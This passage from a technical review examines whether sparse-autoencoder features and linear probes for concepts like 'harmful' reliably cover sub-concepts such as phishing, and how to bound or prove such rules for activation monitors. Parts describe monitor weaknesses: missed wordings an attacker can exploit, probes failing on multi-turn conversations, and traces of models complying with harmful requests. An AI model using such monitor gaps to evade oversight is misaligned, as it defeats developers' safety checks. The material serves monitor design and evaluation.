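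They then developed a measure based on the SAE's feature directions rather than on which features fire. It is the gap between how well the dictionary matches the parent's direction and how well it matches the children's directions on average. Families with lower thresholds should have a larger gap. The correlation between gap and threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. On families they had set aside until the method was fixed, it was −0.61 and −0.91. Replacing the true children with children from other families almost never gave correlations as strong.

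The held-out families make this result more credible, but the failed prediction is a reason for caution. The parent's direction is an average at layer 6 and a principal component at layer 11, where the average did no better than random families. The estimated threshold and the gap also depend on activations for the same words, which could link them for reasons unrelated to sparsity. The controls did not match the random families on word frequency or similarity between words.

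In an experiment on the model's output, adding the parent direction at layer 6 raised the model's score for the correct category, relative to other categories, by 0.052. Adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. The parent and child directions therefore affect the model's output, but the test does not show whether a parent feature becomes active when its child does.

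### Six requirements for a feature hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues test more than implication. Their requirements also cover whether a parent is more general than its children and whether the strengths of the two features make sense together. After checking that each feature is interpretable, they score the links between features as follows:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | Share of parent–child pairs in which the inputs that activate the child are more alike than those that activate the parent |
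| Sibling similarity | Average cosine between the typical inputs of a parent's children |
| Implication | Share of the child's active inputs on which the parent is active |
| Dominance | Where both are active, share of inputs on which the parent is at least as strong as the child |
| Refinement | Share of the parent's active inputs on which at least one child is active |
| Correlation | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child, on inputs where any child is active |

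Refinement need not reach 100%, because a picture can show tennis without showing any of the details that have their own features. Dominance also allows exceptions, because an SAE may detect a racket more clearly than it detects tennis.

The strength scores can reveal problems that the implication score misses. Suppose the "tennis racket" feature has strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images, and "tennis" has strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The parent is active on all four, so implication is 100%. But dominance is 50%, and the correlation is −1 because the parent weakens as the child grows stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. In hard absorption, the parent switches off. Partial absorption could produce the soft form, because if a child feature supplies 0.78 units of the parent for every unit of the child, a stronger child leaves less for the parent feature to add.

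The abstractness score was 94% on ImageNet's class hierarchy, compared with 50% for random pairs. However, a feature that fires on unrelated images also scores as very abstract, so the score can reflect noise rather than generality.

### What SAEs learned from images

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on the activations of three models that process images: CLIP, DINOv2 and the image part of Gemma 4 E2B. Besides the standard Top-K SAE, they tested two Matryoshka SAEs, a hierarchical SAE and a matching-pursuit SAE, whose designs are explained below. The sixth type, EWG-SAE, penalises some groups of features more than others.

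Most of these SAEs don't say which features are parents. The researchers therefore drew a link whenever one feature was active on at least 90% of another's active inputs, giving more weight to inputs on which the child was strong. They then removed very small groups and features with too many children. For CLIP, each SAE had about 6,140 features, and the resulting graphs had these average sizes:

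| SAE type | Features in the graph | Parents | Grandchildren and deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the hierarchies have just two levels, except in the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, where about a third of the features in the graph are grandchildren or deeper. Its lead is smaller on DINOv2, where the share is 16%, compared with 12% for Top-K.

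Some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicate features. About 1,700 features of that SAE overlap heavily with a sibling, meaning that both are active on more than half of the inputs that activate either one. Such pairs are more likely to represent the same concept twice than to represent two kinds of it. Specificity increased most clearly from the first level to the second, and deeper levels differed little.

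Many of the links made sense. One SAE placed several kinds of bird under "birds", and roosters, hens and eggs under "chickens". It also put angels under "birds", probably because of their wings. Swimming pools and billiards tables shared the parent "pool" because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. These links show which features activate together, but a person still has to judge whether the child is a kind of the parent.

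Every type of SAE that produced a hierarchy showed soft absorption. The correlation between parents and their strongest children was positive on average, but negative in a substantial number of families for each type. Standard Top-K SAEs had good scores for abstractness and sibling similarity but low scores for dominance, correlation and refinement, which means their features suited a hierarchy but didn't activate with strengths consistent with one. The trends were similar for all three image models, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to how SAEs are trained.

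The implication score is partly circular, because the researchers used nearly the same quantity to draw the links. They measured the score on new images, so a high score shows that the co-activation is stable. But a pair with severe hard absorption gets no link, so it doesn't lower the score. For example, "tennis" and "tennis racket" are not linked if "tennis" is active on only 85% of the images that activate "tennis racket". Hard absorption mostly shows up as missing links, and nobody can tell from the graph how many are missing.

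When Grandien and colleagues drew the links with a similarity measure instead, the implication scores fell substantially. The matching-pursuit SAE, which had produced no graph for CLIP, now produced one with an implication score of 12%. A test can avoid the circularity by starting from labelled concepts, such as "starts with s" and "starts with st", matching a feature to each, and checking whether the child's feature is active only when the parent's is.

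### Training SAEs to keep the parent on

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the input by itself. The dictionaries have sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m$, where $m$ is the total number of features, and training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors from the first $m_1$ features, the first $m_2$ and so on. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced this version, with sizes either fixed or drawn at random during training.

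The effect is clearest on the input $p+c$. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent feature but not the child. If the parent feature is on, the reconstruction omits $c$, for a squared error of 1. If it is off, the reconstruction omits $p+c$, for a squared error of 2. Absorption therefore increases the small dictionary's error, because the child feature isn't available to reconstruct $p$ when the parent feature is off. This protection against absorption disappears if both features are in the same part of the dictionary.

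Matryoshka training may also lose narrow features sooner as $\lambda$ increases. If the first feature is fixed to the parent direction, then in the *HiPACE* model each child's residual adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes an error of $a^2$. The SAE therefore keeps the residual only when $\lambda < a^2$, which is 0.25 in the earlier example, whereas ordinary training keeps child features up to $\lambda = 0.375$. This fits Grandien and colleagues' results, in which the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries had less absorption than the standard one but learned mostly broad features, and its parents were no more abstract than its children.

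The version with nested sparsity did better. It must reconstruct the input with its 64 strongest features, then with its 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them. When the budget is large, training gains little by using one fewer feature, which may be why parents and children were active together more often. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested dictionaries are also limited because separate training runs need not produce the same general features. A developer who retrains the SAE may have to find the "harmful" feature again and repeat the tests.

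A matching-pursuit SAE picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposed it as a way to learn hierarchies. But if the dictionary contains the absorbing feature $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature matches $p+c$ perfectly, so nothing remains and the parent doesn't switch on. In tests on GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs had clearly more absorption than Top-K SAEs, although they gave the most accurate reconstructions.

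### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

In two other designs, a child cannot be active without its parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical SAE in which each broad feature has its own small SAE with, for example, 16 narrow features. The small SAE runs only when the broad feature is active, and it keeps at most one of its features. The design follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a part specific to corgis.

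Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE and had less absorption on the first-letter test. They also translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. The hierarchical SAE had 14 to 20% fewer mismatched features, depending on the languages, which suggests that it duplicates concepts less.

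Their evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. In one, a "marriage" feature has narrower features for divorce, engagement and marriage. All three concern the same topic, but a divorce is not a kind of marriage.

When Grandien and colleagues trained this design on images, its abstractness score was close to zero, far below the 50% expected by chance. Many of the narrow features fired on images with nothing obvious in common, which counts as very abstract under this score. The broad features were fairly coherent, for example one for kitchens and living rooms, so the low score doesn't mean that the narrow features represented more general concepts than the broad ones.

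The result may not carry over to Muchane and colleagues' original design. To keep the total number of features equal across designs, Grandien and colleagues used 361 broad features with 32 active per image, so each was active on about 9% of images on average. Muchane and colleagues used up to about 16,000 broad features with 32 active per token, so at the largest size each was active on about 0.2% of tokens on average. Features that are active so much more often are less likely to represent one clear concept.

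The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues can have more than two levels and does not fix which children belong to which parent. During training, it periodically moves inactive child features to parents that are often active or reconstruct their inputs poorly. Each level, combined with those above it, must reconstruct the input, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

To exclude parents that are active at the right times but unrelated in meaning, Cao and colleagues train a probe to recognise the inputs on which the child is active. The pair passes if both features' directions are among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe's. One feature with no clear meaning fired on 20% of all tokens and was active wherever many narrower features were, but it failed this check. The Tree SAE had many more passing pairs than the other designs, though it had an advantage because its training encourages this kind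 of match. On absorption, it did about as well as a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, and better when the dictionary was small.

The rule that a child can fire only when its parent does may also create false parents. The feature for time words that fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat" came from a Tree SAE. If training had made a political feature a child of the time feature, it would also have favored turning the time feature on for political words so that the child could fire. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tree's pairs fail their check, and that the Tree SAE has more features that never fire than other SAEs do.

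The designs compare as follows:

| Design | What it does about the parent | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Penalises a silent parent in the small dictionaries or budgets | Less absorption than Top-K | More consistent co-activation; soft absorption remains |
| Matching pursuit | Subtracts each feature before choosing the next | More absorption than Top-K | No hierarchy found for CLIP |
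| Hierarchical SAE | Blocks a child whose parent is off | Less absorption than a standard SAE | Narrow features often lack a clear meaning |
| Tree SAE | Blocks a child whose parent is off, and reassigns children | Absorption similar to Matryoshka | Not tested |

The absorption results for language models come from spelling tasks, where every word has a known first letter. It is an open question whether the gains extend to categories such as fraud.

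Blocking a child feature whenever its parent is off also satisfies activation implication, without necessarily improving the parent. Suppose a standard SAE's fraud feature fires on 80 of 100 phishing emails, and its phishing feature fires on those 80 and 15 more. The implication score is 80/95, or 84%. If the SAE instead blocks the phishing feature whenever the fraud feature is off, the score rises to 100%, but the fraud feature still misses 20 emails. A monitor that flags an email when either feature fires would then miss 20 emails instead of 5. To find out whether the parent has improved, a developer has to count the labelled phishing emails that activate it.

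## Proving or bounding a subsumption rule

A "harmful" detector that fires on every labelled phishing email in a test set may still miss the next one. A developer can treat "whenever the child concept (phishing) applies, the parent (harmful) applies" as a specification, a statement that a system must satisfy on every input in some range. Sampling bounds how often the system violates the specification, a proof rules out violations throughout a chosen region of activation space, and some classifiers satisfy the specification by design.

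### Bounding the violation rate by sampling

Suppose the detector misses a fraction $p$ of phishing requests. The chance that it misses none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest miss rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Carter and Woolson derive this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004) for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 300 phishing requests without a miss, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. One miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

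Bounding rare failures takes much larger samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that lowering the bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes more than 2,995 prompts with no failures, while the largest of the eight test suites it reviews has 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in one suite, StrongREJECT.

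The sample must consist of requests to which the child concept applies. If one request in 1,000 is phishing, 300 random requests contain no phishing 74% of the time, so a clean result would be almost no evidence for the rule. The requests must also be independent, so 300 rewordings of ten emails would not qualify, and the developer must not have used them to set the detector's threshold. Testing many rules at once requires more data. To be 95% confident in a 1% bound for all 66 categories of SALAD-Bench together, a developer would need about 715 clean samples per category, instead of the 299 needed for one category alone.

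### When the inputs change

The bound covers only requests drawn in the same way as the sample. If the mix of requests changes, the miss rate can rise by up to the total variation distance between the old and new mixes, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of requests. For example, a distance of 0.05 raises a bound of 1% to 6%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) states this limit for risk in general. An attacker who has found one wording that the detector misses can send only that wording, which raises the miss rate to 100%.

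*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of encountering a kind of failure that testing has not found. The bound allows for differences between testing and deployment if the developer knows what they are, but developers usually don't know how their users or attackers will change.

Detectors that read activations have a further weakness, because the relation between activations and labels can change. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on other tasks did badly on long answers, but probes trained on the same task could still do well, so the information was there in a different form. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models struggled with long texts and multi-turn conversations.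 A clean test on 300 single-message phishing requests therefore gives no bound for a phishing request in the twentieth turn of a conversation.

### Unit tests with unseen children

Adding a new child concept also changes the inputs. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested this case with a specification modelled on software unit tests, which check whether each part of a program does what it should. The system must provide one function to detect a concept in an activation and another to remove the concept.

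Their images show simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, is horizontal, oval and clean-edged, so "dax" falls under "oval". They ran four tests on five image networks:

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The system names the class correctly | About 98% correct |
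| Token of type | A detector for "oval" also works on classes it was not trained on | Passed, with accuracy depending on the training classes |
| Modular | Removing "horizontal" leaves "oval" detectable | Mostly passed |
| Causal | After the removal of layout, the system can no longer tell layouts apart when naming classes | All five networks failed |

The second test comes closest to subsumption because it measures whether a parent concept's detector covers children that were not in its training data. Detectors trained on a single class per concept were right about 75% of the time on new classes, compared with 33% for guessing on layouts and shapes and 50% on edges. Training on more classes improved the results. A "harmful" probe may well improve in the same way if it is trained on several kinds of harm instead of one.

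The last test failed because the networks still distinguished layouts far above chance after the removal. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may store "oval and horizontal" as a single unit and use that unit to name the class. They leave open whether activating this unit entails activating "oval". The removal method may also explain the failure, because it deleted only the most prominent direction for each concept, and deleting more damaged every concept.

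### Proof over a region

A proof covers every activation in a region, including ones that no test has produced. It needs a formula for when the child applies, so it concerns the child's detector and not the human label. For two linear probes and a box, the check is

$$\text{minimise } w_p \cdot a \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_c \cdot a \ge t_c, \quad l_i \le a_i \le u_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

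This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of coordinates. If the minimum is above the parent's threshold $t_p$, the rule holds everywhere in the box. Otherwise the solver returns an activation that violates the rule. Without the box there is almost never a minimum, because one half-space can contain another only when their boundaries are parallel.

Whether the rule can be proved depends largely on the region chosen. Suppose two coordinates each run from 0 to 1, the child fires when $x_2 \ge 0.7$, and the parent fires when $x_1 \ge 0.4$. Over the whole square the rule fails, for instance at (0, 0.7). But suppose that in real activations $x_2$ never exceeds $x_1$ by more than 0.2. Adding this constraint raises the minimum of $x_1$ where the child fires to 0.5, which proves the rule over the smaller region. If the region shrinks to a single activation,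 the proof shows no more than running both detectors once would.

The developer also has to show that real activations stay in the region, usually by sampling. If the activations for 300 fresh phishing requests all fall inside, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of similar requests fall outside. Running the detectors on the same 300 requests would have given the same bound on how often the rule fails, without a proof. But the proof also covers steered activations and hostile prompts, provided that the activations stay inside the region. A monitor can check this for each request as it arrives and raise an alarm if the activation is outside.

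### A specification language for concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, carried out such proofs for image classifiers. They wrote their rules in a small language, $\text{Con}_{\text{spec}}$, with the grammar

$$E ::= (con_1 > con_2) \;\mid\; \text{predict}(c) \;\mid\; \neg E \;\mid\; E \wedge E \;\mid\; E \vee E.$$

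The first expression means that concept 1 is more strongly present in the image than concept 2, and the second means that the classifier outputs class $c$. The rest are "not", "and" and "or", which can be combined to express "if … then". For example, $\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$ requires wheels to be more strongly present than ears in any image the model classifies as a truck. A model satisfies a rule over a set of inputs if the rule is true for every input in the set.

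The strengths come from CLIP's vectors for images and captions. The vector for "metallic" is the average of the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", and the concept's strength in an image is the cosine between this vector and the image's vector. The classifier under test, a ResNet18, has its own activation space, so the researchers fitted an affine map, $z = Ma + d$, from its activation $a$ to CLIP's vector $z$ for the same image. The map explained 79% of the variance on test images.

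They also prove that checking the whole network over a set of images is equivalent to checking only its last part over the activations that those images produce. In this ResNet the last part is a single linear layer, which gives each class $k$ the score $A_k \cdot a + b_k$. To look for a truck with more ears than wheels, the solver therefore has to

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \varepsilon = z \cdot (q_{\text{ears}} - q_{\text{wheels}}) \\
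\text{subject to}\quad & l_i \le a_i \le u_i, \qquad z = Ma + d, \\
& A_{\text{truck}} \cdot a + b_{\text{truck}} \ge A_k \cdot a + b_k \ \text{ for every other class } k,
\end{aligned}$$

where $q_{\text{ears}}$ and $q_{\text{wheels}}$ are the concept vectors scaled to length 1. Cosines are not linear, but both are divided by the length of $z$, which cancels when the solver compares them. A negative maximum proves the rule, and a positive one measures how badly an activation in the box can violate it.

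### What the solver proved on RIVAL-10

RIVAL-10 has about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as "wheels" and "hairy". An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Pairing each class's relevant attributes with its irrelevant ones gave 522 comparisons, 72 of them for trucks. Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only the comparisons that held on over 95% of training images, and each attempt took at most a few seconds.

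They drew the boxes in three ways. The first method draws one box around the activations of all images that the ResNet assigns to a class. The second leaves out the misclassified images, and violations were smaller. The third splits the class into groups of images that activate similar patterns of neurons and draws a box around each group, giving 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. Violations were smaller still, and different boxes satisfied different rules. Two truck boxes and one car box violated no rule, but each contained only one image.

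CLIP did worse when used as the classifier. In this test, each box was centred on a class's average vector and extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations in each of 512 coordinates. The solver found a counterexample to every rule in every box, and the violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest.

These refutations are weak evidence against CLIP, because the boxes fit the data poorly. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, fewer than one image in ten billion would lie inside even the largest box. Real coordinates are correlated, which raises that fraction but also means many corners of the box correspond to no image. Pictures the researchers generated from the centre of the car box looked like cars, but the solver looks for the worst point, which tends to be far from the centre. The researchers say that many violations came from noise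 in the region, and that nobody knows how to describe the set of realistic inputs exactly.

A proof in this system also depends on how CLIP represents concepts. The affine map was fitted to real photographs, so there is no evidence that it is accurate at the unusual activations a solver finds.

### A predicate that separates child and parent

None of the rules that Mangal and colleagues report checking is a subsumption rule. The obvious way to write one uses their predicate for "the image contains this concept":

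$$\text{hasCon}(con) := \bigwedge_{con_i \ne con} (con > con_i).$$

An image contains a concept only if that concept outranks every other concept on the list. If "dog" and "animal" are both listed, no image can contain both, because each would have to outrank the other. The rule $\text{hasCon(dog)} \Rightarrow \text{hasCon(animal)}$ is then false for every image that contains "dog". Mangal and colleagues say they typically restrict the list to concepts irrelevant to the image, which avoids the conflict but requires knowing beforehand what is in the image.

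A fixed comparison list $R$ that leaves out the child, the parent and all their relatives works better:

$$\bigwedge_{r \in R} (\text{dog} > r) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{r \in R} (\text{animal} > r).$$

Suppose the strengths are 0.28 for "dog", 0.25 for "animal", 0.18 for "truck" and 0.15 for "ship". If $R$ contains all four concepts, the image counts as containing a dog but no animal. If $R$ contains only "truck" and "ship", the image counts as containing both. The check is still linear and takes one linear program for each member of $R$. Each program searches for an activation where "dog" is stronger than everything else in $R$ but that member is at least as strong as "animal".

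The comparison list can still cause false alarms. In a photograph of a dog in a truck, "truck" might score 0.27, below "dog" but above "animal". Harm categories overlap often enough to make this a serious problem. Giving each concept its own threshold avoids the problem, but the thresholds should apply to dot products, because with cosines the length of $z$ would no longer cancel. The test is then the linear program for two probes again.

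### Searching for counterexamples in real inputs

Later work has mostly moved away from proofs over boxes. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparisons to check a model while it runs. The method records which comparisons hold for a new image and tests whether the pattern is more like those of correctly or incorrectly classified images. It detected errors and adversarial images with about 80% accuracy.

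Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose looking for small changes to an input that make a network break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They object that CLIP may confuse similar concepts, such as circles and octagons, and that the method of Mangal and colleagues reads only one layer. They attach linear probes to whichever layers suit each concept, an idea related to *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022), which checked an object detector's output against probes for body parts. Fuzzy logic turns a rule into a number that an attack can push up or down. For "phishing implies harmful", one such number is

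$$s_{\text{phishing}} \times (1 - s_{\text{harmful}}),$$

where $s$ is a probe's output between 0 and 1. It is 0.18 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.8, and the attack tries to bring it close to 1.

A successful attack produces an actual input, whereas the solver may return an activation that no input can cause. But a failed attack doesn't prove the rule. Dankworth and Schwalbe's position paper has no experiments, and its attacks adjust pixels gradually, which has no direct equivalent for words.

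In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts that suffice for a prediction when all other concepts are erased from the activation. Checking whether a set suffices could require trying every combination of the other concepts. They reduce this to a single run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. For one photograph of a ship, "harbour" alone was sufficient. Since a harbour is not a kind of ship, a concept can be sufficient for a model's prediction without being a kind of the thing predicted.

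### Consistency by construction

A developer can also make violations impossible. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, add a last layer that replaces each concept's score $h$ with the highest score among the concept and everything below it:

$$\text{output}_A = \max_{B \sqsubseteq A} h_B.$$

If the network scores a request 0.3 for phishing and 0.1 for fraud, the output for fraud is 0.3. A parent's output is never below its child's, so using the same threshold for both gives consistent answers. Different thresholds can still break the rule, for example if the system flags phishing at 0.5 and fraud at 0.9. *GHiML* (2026), which classifies images of the seabed, calls this method the predominant framework for such problems, and *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends it to other logical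 rules.

The training loss must change too. Suppose the request with those scores is fraud but not phishing. The output for fraud comes from the phishing score, so ordinary training would wrongly raise the phishing score. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's loss leaves out the scores of children that don't apply when computing the term for a correct parent, so training lowers the phishing score and raises the fraud score.

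The outputs are consistent whatever the network has learned. In one experiment, the child class was a small rectangle in a plane, and the parent class was that rectangle together with a larger one. When the small rectangle lay inside the larger one, the parent's own score was high enough throughout the child's region. When the two were apart, the network learned "parent but not child", like a parent feature after absorption, and the parent's output came from the child's score at every point in the child's region. When they partly overlapped, the parent's output came from the child's score at 85% of the points in that region. All three networks would pass any test of output consistency, so only the scores before the last layer can show whether the parent's representation covers the child.

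Taking the maximum also passes a child's mistakes up to its parent. If 66 child detectors each fire wrongly on 0.1% of harmless requests, the "harmful" output could be wrong on up to 6.6% of them. Lowering the child's score to its parent's would be equally consistent but would lose detections, as blocking a child feature does in an SAE. Neither rule helps with new kinds of harm that have no detector.

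Some models apply explicit rules that software can check. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a model whose learned rules translate into propositional logic, so a standard verification tool can prove that it never predicts "pigeon" when it predicts "black wings". The guarantee applies only to the model's predictions, which may still be wrong about whether the bird has black wings.

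Claims that a model is consistent by construction also need checking. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* makes this claim for a classifier that activates a concept when an image lies inside the concept's cone. On photographs of scenes, when a child concept was active, its parent was also active 84% of the time at the loosest setting and 17% at the strictest. The figures for an ordinary model with equally sparse activations were 63% and 8%. Cones guarantee consistency only if the child's cone lies entirely inside the parent's, and the model's training encourages this but does not enforce it.

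## Whether harm categories fall under one harm direction

A "harmful" probe can cover phishing, weapons and hate speech only if the activations for all three share something that harmless requests lack. Researchers found the directions for different harm categories almost identical in one study and nearly perpendicular in another. Much of the difference comes from the examples each team contrasted with a category.

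### Fifty-five harm probes

*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline et al., 2025) trained a linear probe for each of the 55 subcategories in CatQA. Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful questions from its subcategory, such as phishing, from ten prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The probes' inputs were the attention outputs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at every token.

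The probes were right 90% of the time on test data, with little difference between subcategories. But the test data for each probe were only 10% of the data from 20 prompts. If the researchers split the data by prompt, they tested each probe on about two prompts. If they split it by token, tokens from the same prompt could appear in both the training and test data, which would make the test much easier.

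On new data consisting of 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school maths problems, accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A prompt counted as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. That rule makes "harmful" cover every subcategory by definition, like the extra layer that Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz added to their classifiers, so the test doesn't show whether Llama has a general representation of harm.

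To compare the directions, Shah and colleagues put the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The square of each one gives the energy, or total squared length, that the vectors have along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that hold a chosen share $\tau$ of the energy:

$$K = \min\left\{m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{55}\sigma_i^2} \ge \tau\right\}.$$

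At $\tau = 0.95$, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last. If the weight vectors have similar lengths, a typical probe therefore lies within about 13 degrees of a single dominant direction.

The researchers also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes were still right 87% of the time. Their directions were also fairly close to one another, with an effective rank of 1 in every layer at 84% of the energy. So more than one direction separates the harmful questions from the Alpaca prompts.

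Steering Llama away from the dominant direction reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%, but in Qwen2 7B the rate stayed at 100%. Deleting the dominant direction in Llama raised the number of safe responses from 89 to 91 out of 100. Shah and colleagues did not compare these results with random directions or break them down by kind of harm, so the steering results do not show that the direction covers every subcategory.

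### Why a single direction is not a hierarchy

In a hierarchy like the one Park and colleagues describe, the vector for phishing would have a part common to all harm, a part common to fraud, and a part of its own. Suppose these parts are perpendicular, with lengths of 3, 1 and 1. The cosine between the vectors for two kinds of fraud is then 10/11, or 0.91, and the cosine between those for a kind of fraud and a kind of violence is 9/11, or 0.82. CatQA has 11 parent categories with five subcategories each, so there would be 55 such vectors, and capturing 95% of their total squared length would take 25 directions.

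An effective rank of 1 means that the common part makes up almost all of the energy. The other 5% has to include the differences between parents and between subcategories, as well as the noise from training on ten questions. Exactly parallel probes can represent a chain of concepts but not separate siblings.

A small remainder could still contain a hierarchy, and Shah and colleagues looked for one. They clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with CatQA's 11 parent categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The index averaged 0.0003 across the 32 layers and never exceeded 0.072, so the clusters matched the categories no better than chance.

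This is more informative than the effective rank, because a component shared by all the vectors does not change the distances between them and so cannot hide the clusters. Still, Llama may represent the hierarchy even if the probes do not. Ten questions may be too few to estimate what is specific to a subcategory, and some of CatQA's parent categories are debatable. Training two probes per subcategory, on five questions each, would help distinguish these explanations. If two phishing probes are no closer to each other than to a weapons probe, the vectors are too noisy to reveal any hierarchy.

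### The shared baseline

All 55 probes used Alpaca prompts as their harmless examples. Each direction therefore includes whatever distinguishes CatQA's questions from Alpaca's prompts in general. Suppose the direction for category $k$ is $w_k = c + u_k$, where $c$ is a common vector of length 3. The category's own part, $u_k$, has length 1 and is perpendicular to $c$ and to the other categories' own parts. For any two categories,

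$$\cos(w_j, w_k) = \frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + 1} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9.$$

The cosine is 0.9 whether $c$ represents harm or only being unlike Alpaca. In this model, 55 categories also reach an effective rank of 1 at 95% of the energy once $c$ is about 4.3 units long, whatever $c$ represents.

Harmful prompts can differ from Alpaca prompts in trivial ways. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared Alpaca with AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions. Every AdvBench prompt in the sample ended with punctuation, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts did. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark had an AUC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything else.

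Some of what the 55 probes share also seems unrelated to harm. For several probes, Shah and colleagues listed the words in 300 prompts from another dataset that activated each probe most strongly. The top-ten lists for "weapon" at layer 16 and "data theft" at layer 19 had nine words in common, including "the", "spokesman" and "Halifax". The probes also gave high harm scores to words in harmless sentences, such as 0.92 for "weapons" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives and 0.85 for "threat" in a thunderstorm warning.

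A shared baseline can make directions similar even when the category labels are arbitrary. Suppose all the prompts come from one source, and a researcher labels random groups of ten as "fraud", "violence" and so on, then uses another random ten as the baseline. Each group's average activation, including the baseline's, differs from the true average by a random error of squared length $v$. Subtracting the baseline average from a category's average gives a direction whose squared length is about $2v$. Any two of these directions contain the same baseline error, so their dot product is about $v$ and their cosine is about 0.5. With a separate baseline for each category, the cosine would be about 0.

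That calculation applies to differences in means, and trained probes may behave somewhat differently. Researchers can check this by running the whole analysis on random groups. They could also train probes for 55 harmless topics, using questions written in the same style as CatQA's. If cooking and gardening also had nearly parallel directions when compared with Alpaca, an effective rank of 1 would be weak evidence for a direction specific to harm.

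### A baseline that hides what categories share

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem. It uses 1,018 reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out its answer, in which one of four open-weight models at least partly complied with a harmful request. Human annotators first labelled 691 sentences to provide examples and settle the definitions of 16 labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave each of the 56,931 sentences in the traces one of these labels. Ten of the labels are for harmful behaviours, such as providing dangerous technical details or explaining how to avoid detection, three are for safety-preserving behaviours, and three are for neutral ones.

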